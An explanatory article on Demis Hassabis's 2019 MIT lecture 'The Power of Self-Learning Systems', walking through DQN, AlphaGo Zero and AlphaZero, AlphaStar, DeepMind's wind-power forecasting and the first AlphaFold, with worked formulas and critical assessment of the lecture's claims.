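# Demis Hassabis's 2019 MIT lecture "The Power of Self-Learning Systems"

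## The lecture and its case for general learning

Demis Hassabis gave the lecture "The Power of Self-Learning Systems" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 20 March 2019, when he was chief executive of DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded. He used "self-learning system" to mean a program that learns its skill from data or its own experience instead of relying on rules that people write. He made the case for such systems with three of DeepMind's own: AlphaZero, which plays board games; AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II; and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

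Hassabis gave the one-hour talk on a Wednesday afternoon in Lecture Hall 34-101. The MIT Quest for Intelligence hosted it with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), an MIT research centre that studies human and machine intelligence together. In the short abstract posted by CBMM (2019), Hassabis said he would cover some recent DeepMind breakthroughs and discuss the implications of AI research "for scientific and philosophical discovery". The version posted with DeepMind's upload of the recording, Hassabis (2019), *The Power of Self-Learning Systems*, also names the three systems. *The 55-Slide Deck That Predicted AlphaFold, LLMs, and the Next Decade* (Dominguez, 2026) partially describes the 55 slides. A list of the video's chapters is also available, but no transcript has been found.

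Class Central's *The Power of Self-Learning Systems* lists 23 chapters for the lecture, none with a title that mentions philosophy. Hassabis began with how to build a general-purpose learning system, went through the history of computer chess to AlphaZero, and then turned to AlphaStar. The next two chapters cover open issues and remaining challenges. The last part, "Beyond Games", covers wind power briefly and then protein folding. Treacy (2019), who watched the lecture, wrote in *The Power of Self-Learning Systems* that protein folding filled the last twenty minutes.

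Hassabis knew MIT well. Tomaso Poggio, the MIT neuroscientist who led CBMM, described their history in April 2022 when he introduced a later lecture, Hassabis (2022), *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*. In 2009 Hassabis spent a few months in Poggio's laboratory as a visiting postdoctoral researcher. He then won a Wellcome fellowship meant to fund five years of work between London and MIT, but used only a few months of it before leaving to start DeepMind in 2010. He spoke at MIT's 150th-anniversary symposium in 2011 and later joined CBMM's advisory committee. By Poggio's count, he had come back every three years or so to report on the state of AI and of his company. The talk before this one, whose chapters appear in Class Central's *Demis Hassabis*, came after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and much of it was about Go. The 2022 lecture was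 mostly about proteins. The 2019 lecture, given between those two, starts with games and ends with science.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the company's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Written rules and learned ones

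Hassabis built the lecture on a contrast between expert systems and learning systems. According to Dominguez's description of the slides, an expert system relies on knowledge its makers write in by hand and breaks when something happens that they did not foresee, while a learning system works things out from first principles and can carry over to new tasks. Dominguez is an admirer writing for investors seven years later, but his account is credible here because Hassabis had drawn the same contrast in a lecture at the University of Oxford in February 2016. There he called hand-built AI "quite brittle" and gave Apple's phone assistant, Siri, as an everyday example, saying it worked as long as the user kept to the templates.

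His larger example in Oxford was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not have played noughts and crosses, a far simpler game, unless somebody reprogrammed it from scratch. Hassabis was a student at Cambridge during the match and remembered being more impressed by Kasparov than by the machine, because Kasparov kept the match fairly close and could also drive a car and speak several languages.

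In an interview with Sadler and Regan (*Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, a chapter of their book on AlphaZero), Hassabis described a chess program of that type as "hardcoded heuristics combined with brute force search". The heuristics are rules of thumb for judging a position. For example, a rook might count for 5 points and a knight for 3. The program searches millions of continuations and picks the move that leads to the best count. In 2022 Hassabis gave the example of giving up a rook for a knight. The trade puts the program two points down, so the program will make it only if the search finds a way to win those points back within the number of moves it can look ahead. A strong human player, though, may see that this knight, on this square, is worth more than that rook. Programmers can add a rule for the case, but Hassabis estimated that the best engines of this kind already held perhaps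 a thousand rules, and somebody has to balance each of them against the others.

The method fails earlier in Go. The game has more than 10 to the power of 170 possible board positions, too many for search alone to work, and the best players cannot explain how they judge a position precisely enough for a programmer to write it down. This seems a better argument than brittleness, because people could conceivably supply the rules a brittle program lacks, but nobody had the rules for judging Go positions.

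Deep Blue is a slightly awkward example of an expert system, because so much of its strength came from search. DeepMind's board-game programs also search, but as learning systems they use a neural network to judge positions.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and produces numbers as output, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Training means measuring how far the output is from the desired output, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a very large number of examples. When each example comes with the right answer, as with labelled pictures, this is called supervised learning.

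Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers. The program, or agent, observes its environment, acts, and occasionally receives a reward. It must learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The hard part is assigning credit, since the reward for a good action can arrive thousands of steps later. Researchers had worked on the idea for decades, but Hassabis told his Oxford audience that they had mostly applied it to toy problems. DeepMind got its first big result by putting a neural network inside a reinforcement learner.

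### DQN, the Atari player

That program was the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced it in 2013. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, with Hassabis as the last author, gave the full account in *Nature* in February 2015. DQN does not appear in the chapter titles of the 2019 lecture, but it was Hassabis's standard example of general-purpose learning in his 2016 talks, and it is the simplest case of one algorithm for many tasks.

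The tasks were 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of around 1980. DQN received the screen's pixels and the score, and it output joystick actions. The team shrank each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and fed the network the four most recent frames so that it could detect movement. The network had one output for each action the game allowed, between 4 and 18 in total. Each output estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent chose some actions at random to discover things worth learning, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. All its choices were random at first, and the random share fell gradually to one in ten.

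Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ (gamma), which the team set to 0.99. DQN chose an action about fifteen times a second, so a point a hundred choices ahead, or a little under seven seconds away, was worth about 0.37 of an immediate point.

The estimates begin as noise. What improves them is a fact about correct values: the value of an action equals the reward that follows it plus the discounted value of the best action available next. DQN uses the right-hand side of that equation as its target:

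target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ possible there. In the game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network rates "move left" at 4. The agent moves left, the ball knocks out a brick, and the reward is 1. On the new screen, the network rates the best action at 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the error is 5.95 − 4 = 1.95. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the next estimate for "move left" in such a situation. The team capped the error at 1 in either direction, so this update would be the same as for an error of 1. They also capped rewards at 1 in either direction during training, which let them use the same settings for games with very different scoring but meant that DQN could not distinguish large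 rewards from small ones.

The target is itself partly a guess, since the 5 came from the network being trained. Over many updates, real rewards correct the estimates just before them, which then correct earlier estimates, and so on back through the game. But training can also become unstable, and reinforcement learning with neural networks had a reputation for this. Two techniques kept it stable. One was computing targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, which the team updated at intervals so that the target did not shift with every training update.

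The other was experience replay. DQN stored its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trained on random samples from the store rather than on the latest frames. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order keeps relearning the last few seconds. Training in order can also create a feedback loop. If the current best action is to go left, the agent sees mostly the left side of the screen, learns mostly about that side, and may get stuck there. Random sampling from a long memory breaks both patterns and lets the program use each experience many times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance fell severely without replay. They compared the mechanism to the way the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and the subject of Hassabis's doctoral thesis, replays recent events during rest.

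With 50 million frames of training per game, around 38 days of play, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where it clears many by itself. On 29 of the 49 games, DQN reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. "Human-level" in the paper's title refers to this threshold, and the human was one tester with about two hours of practice on each game. The comparison is good evidence that the method works across many games. It is much weaker evidence of how efficiently DQN learned, since the tester needed far less practice.

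DQN fell short on the other 20 games, sometimes badly. Ms. Pac-Man ranked sixth from the bottom, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring anything, ranked last. Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's poor result on Montezuma's Revenge to the need for longer-range planning. Another difficulty is that if random button presses never reach a first reward, r in the formula is always zero and the targets contain only the network's own guesses. Deep reinforcement learning agents continued to fail at Montezuma's Revenge and three other games until Agent57, which DeepMind (2020) announced a year after the MIT lecture.

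Hassabis slightly overstated the case when he told the Oxford audience that DQN did not even know that neighbouring pixels were correlated. DQN used a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small patches of an image, and Mnih and colleagues write that they chose this design because the inputs were images. They also gave the program the number of lives left in games that display it, and they tuned its settings by informal trials on five of the 49 games before fixing them for the rest. This help was slight compared with a thousand chess rules, but it means DQN did not learn entirely "from scratch".

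Only the training method was general at this stage. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. It would also have done no better than Deep Blue on Hassabis's own noughts-and-crosses test. But the team could produce a Pong player by running the same training again, without writing anything about Pong, which was a large practical advantage over Deep Blue.

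### The argument

Hassabis's argument seems to have three premises. This is a reconstruction from the abstract, the order of the chapters, the description of the slides and his remarks on other occasions, and he may never have set the argument out in steps.

1. Learning systems can master tasks for which nobody is able to write adequate rules.
2. In mastering them, they can find knowledge that people lack.
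3. Many scientific problems resemble the games that these systems master, with a vast number of possibilities and a clear measure of success.

Hassabis concludes that general learning is both a tool for science and a way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

DQN supports only the first premise. Its tunnelling strategy in Breakout was surprising for a program, but human players already knew it. Hassabis needed AlphaZero to support the second premise, which he described in 2022 as the power to "discover potentially new knowledge from first principles", and AlphaFold to support the third.

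The three premises are enough to support the half of the conclusion about a tool for science, because such a tool can be as narrow as a trained Atari player, provided that somebody can train a new one for each problem. The half about a road to AGI needs a further step, from a method that learns many tasks one at a time to a single system that can do them all. Hassabis offered one in Oxford in 2016. He said that brains learn by reinforcement, citing studies of dopamine neurons in monkeys, and so reinforcement learning would be sufficient for human-level intelligence if someone could make it work perfectly. But the monkey studies show that brains use reinforcement learning, not what else they use. Hassabis's own slides in 2019 listed memory and language understanding among the problems still to solve.

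## Learning by self-play: AlphaZero and AlphaStar

Hassabis's second premise was that learning systems can find knowledge that people lack. A program that copies experts is poorly suited to this. AlphaZero instead learned by self-play, playing games against itself and training on them. DeepMind developed it from AlphaGo in stages, each time removing something that people had supplied.

### From human games to none

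David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had been trying to apply reinforcement learning to Go since his doctorate. In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that in 2000 the strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves. Silver thought a program could surpass human level only by learning for itself, not by imitating people.

AlphaGo nevertheless began with human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a first network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and its weights were adjusted to win games rather than to imitate human moves. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner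 from a given position. Both networks guided a search, which also played out quick simulated games using hand-designed patterns. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random weights, and its only input was the stones on the board. The team also dropped the hand-designed patterns and the quick simulated games, and merged the two networks into one. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

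AlphaGo Master was a more informative opponent because it had the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The team also trained a copy of the smaller network only to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Learning from human games seems to help a program improve faster at first but limit how strong it can become.

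AlphaGo Zero still used some knowledge of Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so the program could get eight training positions from one. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because it also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where pawns move only forward and the symmetry fails. It used one network design and almost the same settings for all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge AlphaZero was still given: the rules, inputs and outputs laid out to match the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length.

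### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns from it

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v, which ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities serve as a first estimate of which moves are worth considering.

A tree search then looks ahead, using both outputs. It runs as a series of simulations, 800 for each move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the path. The most promising move is the one with the highest value of

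Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores.

For example, suppose there are only two moves, with c = 1 and N = 100. Move A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.1 and n = 60, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/61 = 0.516. Move B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.6 and n = 40, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 10/41 = 0.546. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average so far, because the network rated B highly and the search has tried it less often. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if its average stays at 0.4, A takes the lead again after 14 more simulations.

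In a match AlphaZero plays the move that the search has tried most often. In training it sometimes picks other moves, in proportion to their tries, so that the games vary. Once a game ends, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets. The first, π, is the share of tries that the search gave to each move. The second, z, is the final result: −1, 0 or +1. Training lowers this loss:

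l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search split its tries 70–30 between two moves and the network gave them equal probabilities, the term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.61 if the network also gave them 70–30. The last term penalizes large weights. Here θ stands for all the weights, and c is a different constant from the one in the search.

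The method works because the search usually picks better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves its guesses, and the next search starts from these better guesses.

In his 2022 lecture Hassabis added another step to this loop. Each new version plays a small tournament against the old one and replaces it only if it wins at least 55 per cent of the games. He said both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero worked this way, but only AlphaGo Zero did, using tournaments of 400 games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), the full account of AlphaZero, describes a single network that is updated continually.

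AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training. That famous figure is a little misleading because it leaves out how much computation was involved. The team used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, just to generate the games, and the 2017 version's full nine-hour chess run used 44 million games.

### The match with Stockfish

The main test in the *Science* paper was a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 200-point lead would mean scoring about 75 per cent. AlphaZero won 96 per cent of the games that had a winner, so it was clearly stronger. Its rating lead was modest, but frequent draws between top programs reduce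 the differences between their ratings.

In an earlier 100-game match against Stockfish, published in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo rating points. Critics objected that Stockfish could not save time for difficult moves because each program had exactly one minute per move. They also said that one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions was too little for Stockfish's 64 parallel threads, that Stockfish had no opening book (a library of prepared first moves), and that AlphaZero had more powerful hardware.

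For the longer match, the team allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and gave Stockfish 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. They also ran extra matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won them all by a wide margin. The new conditions and extra matches address most of the complaints. But AlphaZero's lead in the main match was only about half its 2017 lead, so the critics were probably right to object to the earlier conditions, though other details also changed between the two matches.

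The two programs' hardware is hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 processor cores, and Stockfish cannot use TPUs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. The best evidence that hardware did not decide the match is that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The method has also worked outside DeepMind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that Lc0, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero, was still competing at the highest level of computer chess.

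Chess players were more interested in how AlphaZero won. Hassabis summed up its style in 2022 as "mobility over materiality", meaning that it prioritised how freely its pieces could move over how many it had. In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* results, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that the program would give up material early for gains that came only much later. Hassabis's favourite example was a game in which AlphaZero, playing White, sacrificed several pawns and other material to shut in Black's pieces. Black was ahead on material, with a queen and rooks still on the board, but could not move any piece without losing something.

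Fixed piece values make a traditional chess program less likely to make sacrifices, such as giving up a rook for a knight. AlphaZero has no such values, because its network evaluates the whole position by predicting the result of the game. Hassabis slightly overstates the contrast, since Stockfish 8 also scored mobility, king safety and trapped pieces. But it added up these scores using preset weights, whereas in AlphaZero's network the importance of one feature can depend on everything else on the board.

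### AlphaStar and the limits of self-play

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole board, they see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. They have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar by supervised learning on replays of human games. Random actions almost never produce a working army, so a program starting from random play would have had little to learn from. In its use of human games, AlphaStar was closer to the first AlphaGo than to AlphaZero.

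Self-play is also difficult in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version may cycle through them without improving. DeepMind therefore set up a league of agents that trained against one another and against saved older versions. Some agents trained to beat particular rivals, which exposed weaknesses that the rivals then had to fix.

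In January 2019, two months before the MIT lecture, DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Komincz then won a live game, making the record 10–1. Many players complained about AlphaStar's speed. It averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals, but in battles it could act in very fast bursts, more precisely than any human could. The versions that won all ten games could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. The version that lost had to use a camera too, but one game is not enough to show that this was why it lost.

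DeepMind addressed both complaints in an October 2019 paper in *Nature*. The new version of AlphaStar used a camera view, had a stricter limit on its actions, and played on the game's public ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This is better evidence of good strategy than the 10–1 record, but it does not amount to beating the world's best players. At the time of the lecture, only the earlier, more disputed result existed.

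Self-play can leave gaps in Go too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to defeat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that learned largely by self-play. The program found a type of position that KataGo badly misjudges. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned its method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) new attacking programs still won more than half their games against the updated version. The likely reason is that a program in self-play meets only the positions that its own play leads to, so it can be far better than any human at normal Go and still badly misjudge other positions.

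### How much was built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in January 2018. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats an agent's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. The DeepMind programs had the rules of the game, the shape of the board, a convolutional network and tree search, all put there by programmers. (Marcus refers to the three board-game programs collectively as "AlphaStar", a year before DeepMind used the name for its StarCraft player.)

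Marcus also pointed out that DQN, the Atari player, had been closer to a blank slate, with no built-in rules or search. He suspected that DQN could not have mastered Go, and inferred that the later programs owed part of their strength to what people had built in. He had no test of DQN on Go, but AlphaGo Zero's results support his point about search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network playing its first guess was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The network had also learned from the moves the search selected throughout its training.

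The *Science* paper contains a reply of sorts, although Silver and colleagues did not present it as one. They use "tabula rasa" to mean without domain-specific human knowledge or data, and cite the same algorithm's success in several games as evidence. If tree search works equally well for Go, it is not knowledge about chess. AlphaZero also learned chess with a convolutional network, which is a better fit for Go because a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move.

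This reply seems right but incomplete. DeepMind used the same general method for each board game without having to rebuild it. But the method relies heavily on each game's specific rules, which let the search calculate exactly what every move would lead to. DeepMind later removed that advantage with MuZero, which still had tree search built in but learned its own model of each game to search with. MuZero also played Atari games.

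Hassabis said in 2022 that DeepMind first gets a system to perform well and then removes parts to make it more general. Marcus thought this a legitimate strategy and called Hassabis's 2017 presentation of it perhaps the finest example he had seen. His second objection was that a small set of built-in parts that is enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information may not be enough for other problems. AlphaStar partly supports this objection, since it needed human replays and a league. AlphaZero's skill also did not transfer between games; *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

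### Whether the programs found anything new

People already knew much of what the programs discovered. AlphaGo Zero learned standard corner sequences and later preferred new variations. AlphaZero found the common chess openings by itself, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network's internal activity, though it never saw a human game. These rediscoveries are good evidence that self-play finds real features of a game. Hassabis's second premise, though, also required the programs to find something people did not know.

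The best test so far is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., *PNAS*, March 2025), which Hassabis co-authored. The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that are absent from human games, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers represented an idea as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that was consistently stronger along the selected line. They kept an idea only if it was teachable, meaning that another AI program improved after training on examples of it, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, most players would press an attack on the king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero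 instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the scores:

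| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but only by a few puzzles each. Each phase used a third of the puzzles, so the percentage gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them went through the same three phases, so the improvement could have come from learning AlphaZero's ideas, but it could also have come from getting used to the puzzles or from an easier final set. At least one idea, playing for space while behind on material, was not successfully taught, since a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed one afterwards. The preprint said that the results "show" an improvement, and the *PNAS* version changed this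 to "suggest", which fits the evidence better.

Practice explains the grandmasters' comments less well. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and gave reasons why they worked. By 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, had named AlphaZero among the heroes who had recently influenced his play. So the second premise holds for chess, at least in the sense that AlphaZero found good ideas that the best players had overlooked and could then use. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is much easier to check whether a new idea is good in chess than in science or medicine.

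## AI as a tool for science: wind power and protein folding

After AlphaStar, Hassabis turned to problems outside games. Class Central lists a chapter called "Desiderata" between those on wind power and proteins, presumably meaning the qualities he looks for in a problem. Without a transcript, nobody can confirm his 2019 wording, but he gave a list of this kind in his 2022 lecture and has repeated it since.

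### What makes a problem suitable

In 2022 Hassabis said that DeepMind looks for problems with three features:

1. A huge space of possible combinations, too large to search by brute force.
2. A clear objective function, meaning a number to raise or lower, so that the team can tell whether it is making progress.
3. Enough data to learn from, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can produce more, and ideally both.

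The slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, list the same three in almost the same words. In an interview, Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he added that the solution should open up new branches of research. A huge search space is a reason to want a learning system, since simpler methods will fail, but it does not make the problem easier. The system can work because of the objective and the data.

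Go fits because it has far too many positions to search them all, every game ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can simulate as many games as needed from the rules.

Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, fits less neatly. By one estimate a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, and experimenters had published some 150,000 structures to learn from, but the objective is hard to compute. A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, and nobody can calculate that energy quickly and accurately enough for most proteins, so DeepMind trained its programs to match shapes that people had already measured. Unlike a Go program, which can score every game it plays, a protein program therefore gets a reliable score only where an experiment has supplied the answer.

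Posing a good mathematical conjecture fails the test because nobody can write down a score for how deep or fruitful a new conjecture is, even though the space of possible statements is endless and there are centuries of mathematics to learn from. Hassabis made the same point about games in 2022, when he said that AlphaGo had found new strategies in Go but nobody knew how to describe the task of inventing Go to a program.

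### Wind power

*Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* (Elkin and Witherspoon, 2019), published three weeks before the lecture, describes DeepMind's work on Google's wind farms in the central United States. Electricity is often worth more to a grid if the supplier can promise it for a set time, which is hard with wind. DeepMind and Google trained a neural network on weather forecasts and past turbine data to predict the output of 700 megawatts of capacity 36 hours ahead. The system then recommended how much power to promise for each hour, a full day in advance.

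Elkin and Witherspoon reported that machine learning had raised the value of the wind energy by roughly 20 per cent, compared with making no promises about when power would be delivered. This baseline is weak because a conventional forecast would also have let the farms promise some power in advance, so the figure does not show how much DeepMind's forecasts added. Elkin and Witherspoon published a graph of predicted and actual output over three days but did not give the forecast error. The energy company Engie later planned to use the system on 13 wind farms in Germany, according to *Wind in the Forecast*, which repeats the 20 per cent figure without mentioning the baseline.

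Predicting wind power output has a clear objective and plenty of data, but it is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require searching an enormous space. The application is useful, but it is a weak test of whether the methods used for games also work in science.

### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Antibodies, for example, are Y-shaped and latch on to viruses and bacteria. In a 2024 article for *Chemistry World*, Durrani recounts how the biologist Christian Anfinsen unfolded one protein and found that it always folded back into its original shape. The sequence of amino acids therefore seemed to determine the shape, so in principle somebody could predict the shape from the sequence. This would be useful because sequences are cheap to read, while measuring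 a single shape can take months or years.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying every possible shape of a protein would take aeons, even at trillions of shapes per second, yet real proteins fold within seconds, and some within milliseconds. Hassabis finds this encouraging because something must be guiding the process, and a program might be able to learn what it is.

Hassabis first heard about the protein folding problem from a friend at Cambridge in the 1990s. While in Poggio's laboratory, he came across Foldit, a puzzle game in which players bend a protein chain to lower its energy. The best players sometimes made moves that temporarily raised the energy because they saw that these would lead to a better shape. Few of them were biologists, so Hassabis concluded that they were using intuition, much as Go masters do. Once AlphaGo had imitated the intuition of Go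 masters, he thought a program could do something similar for proteins. DeepMind started the project almost as soon as the team returned from the 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

### The first AlphaFold

The AlphaFold that Hassabis presented at MIT worked in two stages, which match the titles of the last two chapters, "Training the NN via supervised learning" and "Structure optimization". Senior, Evans and colleagues gave the full account ten months later in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020).

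AlphaFold began by looking up similar sequences in protein databases. Related proteins usually keep the same general shape while their amino acids change over evolution. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded protein, because a change at one often needs a matching change at the other. Other groups already used this clue to predict which amino acids touch.

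A convolutional network, similar to those that recognise images, used the sequence and these statistics to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs. For each pair, the network estimated the probability that the distance fell within each of 64 narrow ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The team trained the network on 29,427 protein domains (sections of protein that fold as units) whose shapes were known.

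The second stage looked for a shape that fitted the predictions. The main part of its score was

V = −Σ log P(dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in the proposed shape, P is the probability the network gave that distance, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a distance of about 8 Å and 0.05 to about 12 Å. Placing the pair 8 Å apart adds 0.69 to the score and 12 Å apart adds 3.00. The program seeks a low total, so it places them about 8 Å apart unless doing so raises the scores of other pairs by more than it saves. The full score also corrected for distances common in all proteins and had terms for the angles along the chain and for overlapping atoms.

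The program then adjusted the angles in small steps that lowered the score, a procedure called gradient descent. It repeated this from thousands of starting shapes and kept the best result. When Senior and colleagues removed the distance predictions, the average match to the true shape, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing any of the other terms made little difference, so most of the accuracy came from the network that had learned from known structures.

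DeepMind tested AlphaFold at CASP13, the 2018 round of a blind test that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, and each team predicts the shapes from the sequences. Of the 104 domains in that round, 43 had no good template, meaning no similar protein of known shape to copy from. AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 with high accuracy, and the next best of the 98 groups predicted 14. On the assessors' combined score for these domains, AlphaFold led by 68.3 to 48.2, or 42 per cent. Hassabis seems to have been rounding up this lead when he said "almost 50%" in 2022.

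Reactions varied. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that most academics he spoke to there were asking some version of "What just happened?" John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Durrani that it was "a surprise, but not one that blew your socks off", since several groups had taken similar approaches and some came close. In Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the computational biologist Jinbo Xu also called DeepMind's approach broadly similar to other teams'. DeepMind had a large lead, but its program did not produce a highly accurate prediction for 19 of the 43 hard domains. Protein folding was therefore a promising example at the time of the lecture, but still an unsolved problem.

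### Generality against knowledge of proteins

AlphaFold counts as a self-learning system in Hassabis's sense because it learned from data. But it did not learn by self-play, and it depended on decades of laboratory measurements and on what biologists knew about evolution. In an earlier attempt closer to DeepMind's games work, a few researchers spent a week-long hackathon trying to train a reinforcement learning agent to play Foldit. The AlphaFold project grew partly out of that hackathon, but the program that won CASP13 did not use such an agent.

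AlphaFold 2 was even more specialised. John Jumper, who took over the project after CASP13, told Durrani that the first version had been "pretty close to a pure deep learning" approach, with a network designed for images. The team spent about six months improving it as much as they could and decided it would never be accurate enough. They then redesigned the system around what they knew about proteins. Hassabis said in 2022 that when a system's output is valuable enough in itself, "maybe you should relax the constraint of being general". In his Nobel slides, he calls AlphaFold 2 "a hybrid system".

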